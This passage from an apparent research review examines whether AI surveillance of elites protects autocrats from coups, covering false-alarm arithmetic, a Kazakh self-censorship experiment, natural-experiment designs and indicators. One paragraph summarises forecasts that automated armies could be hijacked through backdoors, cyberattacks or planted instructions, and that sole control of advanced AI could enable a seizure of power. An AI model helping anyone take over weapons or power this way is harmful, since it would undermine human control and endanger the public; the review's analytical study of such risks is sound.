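Ordinary officials can also resist a ruler quietly, by delaying or leaking, because he cannot see everything they do. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI is making officials easier to monitor by merging records that used to sit in separate systems, which lets leaders identify and punish the disloyal on a large scale.

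If this is right, it weakens the coercive dilemma that Greitens describes, because a small office with good software might replace a large agency with informants throughout society.

In a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about how much AI can do alone. They point out that China's Communist Party still depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, and that recorded protests have kept rising as digital controls have tightened. They conclude that AI has not given established autocracies total control. It may do more for governments that are becoming autocratic, which can now buy parts of a system that China took decades to build.

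The rise in protests is weak evidence that surveillance fails, because there might have been even more without it. Carrozza and colleagues accept this, and *AI-tocracy* found that facial recognition did reduce local unrest. Carrozza and colleagues' argument is also about the public rather than the elite.

The point about newcomers may matter more for coups, since coups are most common in countries that never had an extensive surveillance network. Some of these governments are spending heavily on AI surveillance. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on it. But facial recognition and "safe city" packages are better at monitoring streets than at detecting a plot within the military.

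Software also leaves the ruler dependent on the people who act on its findings. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. A ruler who learns that his chief of staff is plotting still needs someone willing to make the arrest. As long as rulers need such people, the older research on how soldiers choose sides should still apply.

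### Control by a handful of people

Chinese policy favours central control of AI. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, a translation of guidance from China's internet regulator, advises lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors. If police forces followed this advice, a regional leader like Bo would find it harder to run his own surveillance system. But the shared system's administrators could see much more than Bo ever did. Cowhig notes that the results depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as suspicious.

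At least one senior figure in China's anti-corruption apparatus has gained military power. Zhang Shengmin, a deputy secretary of the party's discipline commission, is also the only general left on the Central Military Commission, according to ORCA's *China's Anti-Corruption Work Is Set to Get Even More Intense* (2026). This is what we would expect from the rival-weapon route, but Xi may simply trust him, and no public evidence connects his rise to AI.

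The biggest break with the past would come if AI controlled weapons as well as surveillance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that automated armies could make coups more likely, because plotters could take them over through backdoors, cyberattacks or instructions planted by insiders. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how one person with exclusive access to advanced AI could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might raise the alarm. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might then be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

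These are forecasts, and no known coup has happened this way. If they came true, most research on coups would no longer be a useful guide. Singh's theory explains how undecided soldiers choose a side, and Eschenauer-Engler's results on censorship probably depend on what those soldiers hear. Automated weapons under central control would leave few undecided soldiers to persuade. A ruler who alone controlled these weapons would be much safer from his generals but vulnerable to the few technicians who maintained them.

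China's leaders appear to see AI as a source of risk as well as protection. Chen Yixin, who heads the country's main intelligence agency, has reportedly warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power (The News International, *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact*, 2026).

### Missed plotters and false accusations

A ruler who can read everything still has to work out who is dangerous. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better AI can shift but not remove the trade-off between missing plotters and accusing innocent people. One reason is that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for.

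The people who run the system can also corrupt it. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned people's Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about frozen bank deposits.

Suppose that five of 1,000 senior people are plotting, and that a system detects 90 percent of plotters but wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal people. It will flag four or five plotters and about 50 loyal people. The table compares this with the result at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, then adds investigators who confirm 80 percent of the plotters they examine and clear 90 percent of the loyal people.

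| System | Plotters accused | Plotters missed | Innocent people accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent false alarms | 4.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 0.5 percent false alarms | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 5 percent, then investigators | 3.6 | 1.4 | 5 | 42% |
| 0.5 percent, then investigators | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 88% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent makes the system far more useful, since about half of its accusations are then correct. Human checks also help, but they clear some real plotters, so the choice that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe remains.

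The result also depends on how often the ruler runs the system. If he screens everyone each month and the errors are independent, a system with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent would flag about 58 loyal people at least once a year, slightly more than a single screening at 5 percent. But the system would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, so the total would be lower.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a ruler who watches his elite than for one who watches the whole country. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a 99 percent accurate system that scans a million people to find ten threats. It would wrongly flag about 10,000 people, so only one flag in 1,000 would be correct. With the same accuracy, a search for five plotters among 1,000 senior people would produce five correct flags and ten false ones. They also accept that AI works well for identifying known individuals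 and for sorting leads that humans then review. A ruler already knows the names of everyone in his elite and can have people investigate each flag.

He may also tolerate many mistakes. In 2025, the party's discipline authorities opened cases against 181 officials whom the central leadership manages directly (Yang, *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work*, 2026). In the first three months of 2026, they opened cases against 30 officials of provincial or ministerial rank and punished 56 (Caixin, *China Campaign Against Graft Is Targeting More Senior Officials*, 2026). Fifty false accusations a year would not stand out much among that many cases. The ruler could also move suspects to harmless jobs instead of arresting them. If Baturo and Olar are right about reshuffles, this would disrupt a real plot while leaving innocent people with something to lose.

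A ruler can tolerate only some false accusations. Wrongly accusing even five commanders with troops near the capital is more dangerous than wrongly accusing fifty ministry officials, who can do little to him, because the commanders might decide to act before he does.

Nobody knows what false-alarm rate a real system would have. A model trained on past cases would have few genuine plots to learn from. If it were trained on a list of people the ruler had purged, some of them would have been innocent, and the model might only learn to recognise who is out of favour. Language models partly avoid this problem because they can interpret conversations without special training on past plots. They would still have to tell a conspiracy from ordinary complaints among people who expect to be overheard.

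### Do insiders censor themselves more?

An inaccurate system could still prevent plots if people believed it worked. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", and expect the fear to fade once people see the system make mistakes. Karpa's *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026) reports a November 2023 online experiment that tested how 5,025 people in Kazakhstan reacted to the thought of surveillance.

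Karpa randomly assigned participants to read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity, an assurance that encryption protected their answers, or neither. Karpa then asked them about protest, sanctions on Russia and the war in Ukraine, and let them decline to answer. The reminder increased refusals by 3.3 percentage points, while the assurance had no measurable effect. Most of the increase came from the question of whether protesting for political change is justified, which 29 percent of people declined to answer even without a reminder.

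The effect was much larger among people who followed foreign media (6.1 points, against 0.9 for everyone else). Karpa attributes this to better-informed people having a clearer sense of which opinions are dangerous. But followers of foreign media were less likely to refuse overall. Karpa acknowledges that people who followed only domestic media may already have been censoring themselves so much that a reminder could add little. People with higher education also reacted somewhat more strongly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

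The foreign-media users whom Karpa calls an informed elite made up about a third of the sample and had no special access to power. Ministers and generals might react more strongly to surveillance, since they know what the state can do and what happened to colleagues it caught. Or they might react less, because they are already careful and a reminder would tell them nothing new. Refusing to answer a stranger's survey is also very different from refusing to listen to a trusted colleague who wants to remove the ruler.

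About 11 percent of Karpa's participants, roughly 550 people, worked for a government organisation. Divided among three groups, they were too few to detect a six-point effect reliably, and probably few of them were senior enough to take part in a coup.

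## Natural experiments and indicators that could settle the question

Researchers cannot randomly assign surveillance systems to rulers. Rulers choose whether to buy them, and their reasons may also affect the risk of a coup. Simply comparing buyers with non-buyers can therefore bias the estimated effect of surveillance on coup risk upward or downward.

Suppose a digital repression system halves the yearly risk of a coup attempt, but only frightened rulers buy it. Their risk falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, while rulers who did not buy it face 4 percent, so the system looks harmful. Now suppose the system does nothing and only secure rulers buy it. If they face a risk of 2 percent and everyone else faces 6 percent, the system appears to cut the risk by two-thirds.

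### Do rulers adopt surveillance when they are afraid or when they are safe?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,636 export deals for facial-recognition technology between 2008 and 2021. Among autocracies and weak democracies, a rise of one standard deviation in unrest made a deal with a Chinese supplier 7 to 10 percentage points more likely in the same year. The simplest estimate is not significant at the 5 percent level, but estimates that control for each country's own trend and total trade are. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

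Unrest differs from a coup threat, and this measure of it even includes investigations and expressions of disapproval. But protest probably raises coup risk, so governments that buy surveillance technology during unrest are likely to be in more danger than usual from their own elites too. That would make surveillance look less protective than it is.

Research on the army suggests the opposite. *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* (Sudduth 2017) finds that rulers do less to weaken their armies as the risk of a coup rises, because soldiers who can threaten a coup can deter the ruler from acting against them. Kyzym's *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* finds that dictators add rival armed forces after a failed coup, although the effect is moderate. If rulers install surveillance of officers at these same times, it will appear to have produced security that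 they already had.

A ruler might buy phone-tapping software at a time when he would not dare to create a new presidential guard, because generals can see a new guard but may never hear about a software contract.

### When rulers create secret police

The best evidence on the timing of surveillance comes from research on secret police. In *Guardians of the Regime*, Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues (2025) studied 120 autocracies between 1951 and 2018 and found that rulers created such agencies only 31 times, in 29 countries. They started with 44 possible predictors, measured a year earlier, and ran four versions of a statistical procedure that keeps only the variables that help with prediction.

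In all four, a ruler was more likely to create a secret police agency where:

- protest was more common and organised movements against the political system were stronger
- neighbouring countries had recently had successful coups
- the country was richer and spent more on its military
- the ruler had concentrated more power in his own hands

Older regimes were less likely to create a secret police force, as were regimes that already repressed civil society heavily. Neither a coup attempt in the previous year nor the time since the last attempt remained a predictor in any version of the analysis. Mehrl and colleagues conclude that rulers create secret police to prevent threats from developing, mainly threats from outside the regime.

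The result on coup attempts is weaker than it sounds. Attempts occurred in about 6 percent of the autocratic country-years that Choulis studied. At that rate, about two of the 31 agencies would have been created the year after an attempt by chance alone. If an attempt doubled the odds that a ruler would create an agency, the expected number would still be only three or four. No method could reliably distinguish that from chance with so few agencies. A ruler may also fear a coup that nobody has attempted, which a count of attempts would miss.

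The estimates for some of the outside threats are uncertain too. Those for protest and neighbouring coups are only about 1.5 to 1.8 times their standard errors, compared with 1.9 to 2.3 times for personal power and 1.9 to 3.9 times for military spending. All these ratios overstate the strength of the evidence, because Mehrl and colleagues used the same data to choose the variables and to estimate their effects.

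These findings help show the direction of bias in a simple comparison of coup risk. Protest and nearby coups probably accompany higher risk, so they would hide some of the protection that secret police provide. Wealth probably accompanies lower risk, so it would exaggerate that protection. Personal power could bias the comparison either way, since allies may strike while a ruler is still gathering it but have little chance once he has finished. Mehrl et al. suggest that colleagues whom the ruler has already pushed aside cannot stop him from creating the agency. Those colleagues could not easily remove him either.

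The estimate that secret police halve coup risk is more likely too large than too small, because money and personal power are the firmer predictors. Choulis's controls for the economy and the army should remove part of the exaggeration. For digital tools, the purchases during unrest suggest that estimates could well understate any reduction in coup risk. When Mehrl and colleagues applied the same models to rival armed units, several predictors reversed direction, so a finding about one kind of security force may not hold for another.

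Analysts can adjust for a ruler's personal power, but they have to measure it before the surveillance purchase. If surveillance helps a ruler concentrate power, adjusting for his power after the purchase would remove part of the effect they are trying to measure.

### Staggered purchases from foreign vendors

Governments have bought surveillance systems in different years, which gives researchers a better comparison than buyers against non-buyers. They can set the change in coup risk among countries that bought a system against the change over the same years in autocracies that had not yet done so:

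effect = change among buyers − change among those yet to buy

If the risk fell from 8 to 5 percent among buyers and from 6 to 5 percent among the others, the estimated effect is a cut of two percentage points, which is the three-point fall among buyers minus the one-point fall among the others. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the countries and anything that affected both groups equally, such as the worldwide decline in coups.

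Data for this design already exist. Beraja and colleagues' dataset of facial-recognition deals includes dates, and *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, identifies 73 agreements in 52 countries for urban surveillance packages from Huawei, a Chinese company.

The design assumes that coup risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups if nobody had bought anything. Unrest makes this doubtful. If the buyers' 8 percent risk was a temporary peak during a crisis, it would have fallen anyway, and researchers would wrongly credit the system with the drop.

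Researchers usually test the assumption by checking that the two groups followed similar paths before the purchase. That check could easily miss the problem here. Beraja and colleagues find that deals increase in the year of unrest but not in the years just before or after, so a buyer could look normal until the year a crisis drove it to buy.

A useful test would compare governments that respond to a crisis by buying street cameras with those that buy equipment for intercepting phone calls. Only the interception equipment would reveal much about a general. If coup attempts or purges changed only where governments bought it, the crisis would be a less likely explanation for the change. The deals that Beraja and colleagues collected are a poor source for this test, because they concern facial recognition and, on average, about 10 of every 13 that a country signed were for "smart city" systems.

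Another solution would be to find purchases that depended on the seller's circumstances instead of the buyer's fears. Chinese aid doesn't seem to provide such cases. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more of it were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance technology, even though Chinese loans and infrastructure might make the equipment easier to acquire.

Even a perfect comparison would include few coup attempts. Forty buyers, each observed for five years, would give 200 country-years and, at a yearly risk of 3 percent, only six attempts. The design is more likely to detect effects on more common outcomes, such as the dismissal of senior officers. It would also tend to understate any effect, because vendors keep many contracts secret and some governments in the comparison group would already have the technology.

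### Sudden loss of supply

When a surveillance vendor withdraws or a foreign government imposes sanctions, the decision comes from outside the country, so it is less likely to reflect how safe the ruler feels. Researchers could compare autocracies that relied on the vendor with similar ones that used a different supplier. If surveillance protects rulers, coup attempts or open disputes among elites should increase in the first group after the cut-off.

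This test assumes that the cut-off affected the elite only through surveillance. Broad sanctions would almost certainly violate that assumption, because they also freeze ministers' bank accounts and reduce the money available for soldiers' pay. Governments also often impose sanctions in response to a massacre or a stolen election, when the regime is already in trouble. A company leaving a market for commercial or ethical reasons provides a cleaner test.

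Beraja and colleagues identify three such companies among the 23 American firms in their data. Microsoft announced limits on its exports of this technology in 2018, and IBM and Google also adopted bans. Microsoft and IBM based their restrictions on the type of regime, while Google stopped all sales to governments.

These bans took very little away from autocracies. Over the 14 years of data, autocracies and weak democracies signed an average of fewer than one deal each with American suppliers. They could also buy from Chinese suppliers, and a ban on new sales leaves existing cameras running. A study that found no effect on coups or elite splits would mostly show that the bans had not reduced surveillance.

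Spyware would be a better subject because it stops working when phone makers close the security holes it uses. The phone maker chooses the date for its own reasons, and every government relying on that hole loses access at about the same time. These failures could also help separate two ways surveillance might prevent coups: detecting plotters and frightening them. Plotters who do not know that the spyware has failed will be as frightened as before, so a drop in arrests over the following weeks would show that it had been detecting people. If plotting increased only after news of the failure spread, that would show that fear had been holding people back.

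Such gaps may last only days or weeks, however, and agencies can buy a replacement. Researchers would also need to know which governments used which security hole. A vendor's customer list would not be enough, since the customer could be an agency that never spies on the elite.

### Transfers from one agency to another

To test whether a surveillance system helps whoever runs it against their rivals, researchers need a case in which the system stays the same but its operator changes. For example, a ruler might move phone interception from the police to a new agency. If control of the system helps a faction, the new operator's allies should start to win more promotions and the old operator's allies should lose posts. If the system serves only the ruler, his allies should do well both before and after the transfer.

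Transferring files away from a security chief is a useful natural experiment only if the transfer did not result from a change in the balance of power, and that condition is hard to meet. A ruler usually takes files away from a chief he distrusts or one who has already lost a struggle. In either case, the chief's allies would lose their jobs anyway. A reform that moved control of the files on the same date in every province, regardless of who was in favour, would be much more informative than a single reshuffle in the capital.

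Pollution control in China provides a model for a natural experiment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) studies a 2016 reform that took air-quality monitoring stations away from city governments and gave them to six private companies. The central government divided the cities into 12 groups, and each company won two. City leaders did not choose who would monitor them, and the companies' assignments were unrelated to the cities' economic or environmental characteristics.

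The city governments soon found a way to influence their new monitors by awarding other contracts to the company assigned to them. They became 16.6 percentage points more likely to do so, from a starting rate of 12.5 percent. After they signed such contracts, the stations reported less pollution, but satellites showed no improvement. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this cancelled at least 65 percent of any benefit from the reform in those cities. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to win promotion.

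Ministers and generals have even stronger reasons to win over the people who watch them. Transferring surveillance to a new operator could therefore appear to strengthen the ruler at first, then help whichever faction befriends that operator. Researchers would need to follow careers for several years to see this, and they would have no independent measure of loyalty comparable to a satellite reading.

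### Uneven local rollout

Surveillance projects often begin in some cities or provinces before others. Chen and Zhan (2026), in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, used this kind of rollout in China as a quasi-experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can analyse much like an experiment. Two pilot surveillance projects happened to coincide with two national social surveys, so the researchers could use answers collected for other purposes to study how people responded.

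The study found that new surveillance made citizens significantly more compliant, but the effect faded as people got used to it and reconsidered the risk of breaking the rules. Strengthening the surveillance did not restore the effect. The study measured the behaviour of ordinary citizens, so it provides no direct evidence about elites. But it shows why timing matters, because a study that stopped a year after a ruler began watching his officers might find them obedient and miss a later return to plotting.

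To adapt the design, researchers would use the same uneven rollout to study how officials behave. They would have to assume that, without the new systems, officials in the pilot areas would have behaved like those elsewhere. This assumption fails if the leadership tries new systems first where it already suspects disloyalty or where the governor is especially cooperative.

Research on pollution shows that such studies are possible. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) examined 123 Chinese cities that switched to automatic air monitoring on known dates. Reported levels of one major pollutant rose by 35 percent immediately after the switch, while satellite readings did not change. Local officials had evidently been reporting false figures. Of the 74 cities the researchers could examine individually, 33 had significant under-reporting.

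Cities could automate their pollution monitoring before the official deadline, so an official with something to hide might have picked a convenient date. Greenstone and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis of only the cities that switched on the deadline, and a study of surveillance should do the same. Axbard and Deng found that real-time monitors also made local officials enforce pollution rules more strictly, and that the change came from officials whose performance affected their careers.

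Digital monitoring of state employees is already common enough to study. The sociologist Han Zhang used 51,611 procurement contracts to trace how Chinese cities monitor grid workers, the local employees who watch households and mediate disputes. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), the workers carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that adopted such systems had significantly fewer protests.

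Zhang measures protest, and a grid worker skipping a patrol is very different from a general planning a coup. But the contracts show where and when a government began watching its own people. Researchers could match similar contracts for monitoring more senior officials with records of who travels together, who recommends whom for promotion and who sends complaints to the party's discipline authorities. If surveillance breaks up networks among officials, these contacts should fall in the areas that adopt it first.

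Monitoring a city might only move officials' meetings somewhere else. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, combines 8.2 million street-level images with data on 136,330 protests in China. Cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, with some sign that protests moved to places 200 to 400 metres away. Officials in a monitored city could likewise meet in the next one. A researcher who used the next city as the comparison would then count the same meetings twice, as a fall in one city and a rise in the other, and exaggerate the effect.

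### Opened archives

Archives can reveal plots that never became public and are therefore missing from coup lists. When a regime falls and its successor opens the secret police files, researchers can compare military units that had many informers with similar units that had few. They can also see whether a phone tap, an informer or an accident exposed each plot, and whether the secret police told the ruler.

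Files and memoirs together can even give an estimate of how many plots nobody recorded. Suppose that the files describe 30 plots, former officers' memoirs describe 20, and 12 appear in both. If the two sources are independent, the total is:

total plots = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The secret police would then have found 30 of 50 plots, or 60 percent, and 12 would appear in neither source. But officers may be more likely to write about a plot if it led to their arrest. That would increase the overlap between the sources, so the estimated total would be too low and the secret police would seem more effective than they were.

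The agency probably placed its informers where it expected trouble, which would bias the comparison between units. The units with the most informers would have the most plots even if informers deterred some of them. A better comparison would use units that lost informers for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a routine transfer.

The files can be misleading because secret police may invent plots to please a ruler, and officials often destroy the most damaging papers when a regime collapses. Archives also tend to open only after a regime has lost power, so records from the most successful systems of control are the least likely to be available, and China's are closed.

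Mehrl and colleagues point to recent studies of secret police in East Germany, Poland, Taiwan and Argentina, but the ones they describe cover topics such as public resistance, political imprisonment and agents' careers. They call for more comparison between countries and for worldwide data on the agencies' size, activities and methods. For coups, the most useful addition would be a count of suspected plots within the elite, with the source of each tip and what happened to the suspects.

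Opened state archives could show how much of a regime's protection against coups and elite splits came from collecting information, which AI makes cheaper, and how much came from having loyal people to act on it. They cannot show the effect of language models, because no state that has used these models on its elite has opened its files.

### Which indicators would be informative

Until such studies exist, outsiders have to rely on observable events. The table sets out what each indicator should show under three possibilities after a government adopts AI surveillance of its elite.

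| Indicator | If AI protects the ruler | If AI helps factions | If AI does neither | Can it tell the cases apart? | Data available now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts | Fall | Rise, or come more often from the people who run the system | Follow older causes | Partly: attempts can also fall because rival agencies watch each other | Several public lists, but few events |
| Foiled plots | Rise at first, then fall as people stop plotting | Rise, with some invented to ruin rivals | No change | **No** | The Cline Center's list of conspiracies, which misses secret ones |
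| Purges | Rise as the ruler removes suspects, then fall | Rise as rivals expose each other | No change | **No**, without data on who gains | Data on officers end in the early 2000s; WhoGov lists ministers but not why they left |
| Defections | Fall | Rise as losers flee or change sides | No change | Partly: fear can also stop people from leaving | No worldwide count, and very little on single-party regimes |
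| Coalition size | Shrinks around the ruler | Shrinks around the winning faction, or breaks into blocs | No change | **No** | Country-level estimates to 2023 in Martínez Pérez's study |
| Security chiefs who succeed the ruler | Rarer than before | More common than before | As common as before | Yes, but only over many years and countries | No ready list, but researchers could build one from lists of leaders and ministers |
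| Number of agencies with access | Few, all under the ruler's control | Several, or one that he does not control | Any number | **No**: it shows who could use the system, not what they did | No published count; contracts give partial evidence |

Purges attract the most attention but are among the least informative indicators. Suppose AI is equally likely to protect rulers, help factions or do neither. Suppose also that a large purge would occur within ten years in 60 percent of regimes if AI protects rulers, 60 percent if it helps factions and 30 percent if it does neither. Seeing a purge would then change the probabilities to 40, 40 and 20 percent. The purge would be some evidence that AI had an effect, but no evidence about whether it helped rulers or factions.

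A security chief becoming the country's leader is more informative. To use invented percentages, if this happened within ten years in 2 percent of regimes where AI protects rulers, 10 percent where it helps factions and 4 percent where it does neither, one such case would raise the probability that AI helps factions from 33 to about 63 percent. An indicator is useful only if its frequency differs between the cases. This one would also require patience, since the event would be uncommon in all three.

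Security chiefs have become leaders of single-party regimes, but some did so before governments had AI tools. Yuri Andropov ran the KGB for 15 years and became the Soviet leader in 1982. In Vietnam, To Lam led the Ministry of Public Security until 2024 and became head of the Communist Party that August. To Lam's rise does not show that digital tools helped him, because security chiefs have always known their colleagues' secrets. Researchers would have to show that security chiefs have succeeded rulers more often since governments adopted these tools, and distinguish the chiefs whom rulers chose as heirs from those who forced their way in.

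More detail would make the weak indicators more useful. After a purge, official biographies often show where the replacements worked before. The purge probably strengthened the ruler if most of them had served under him, or the security chief if most had served under the chief. It also matters whether the ruler can still replace the chief every few years. It is a warning sign if a chief stays in his post through several purges while his former subordinates fill the vacancies, and a count of purges would not show this.

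Repeated measurements are safer than a single one. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its criteria for identifying threats and then abruptly loosens them. Purges could therefore rise suddenly after a change in the software's settings, even if the number of plotters stayed the same.

Coalition size must be interpreted with similar care in the regimes of most interest here. Martínez Pérez expects AI surveillance to increase cohesion less in older ruling parties, which would include those of China and Vietnam. Even if coalition size changes little in these parties, surveillance may still have altered the balance between the ruler and his colleagues. Older parties may also have rules that keep a politburo the same size after its members have lost their influence.

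The most important missing data are the dates when agencies gained access to systems that could monitor the elite. Procurement records could supply some of these dates, but they are becoming harder to get. Fisman and colleagues report that China's government procurement database once gave the public nearly all contracts since 2015, but since 2024 has shown only the last three years. Researchers who want to study today's purchases will have to save the records before they disappear.
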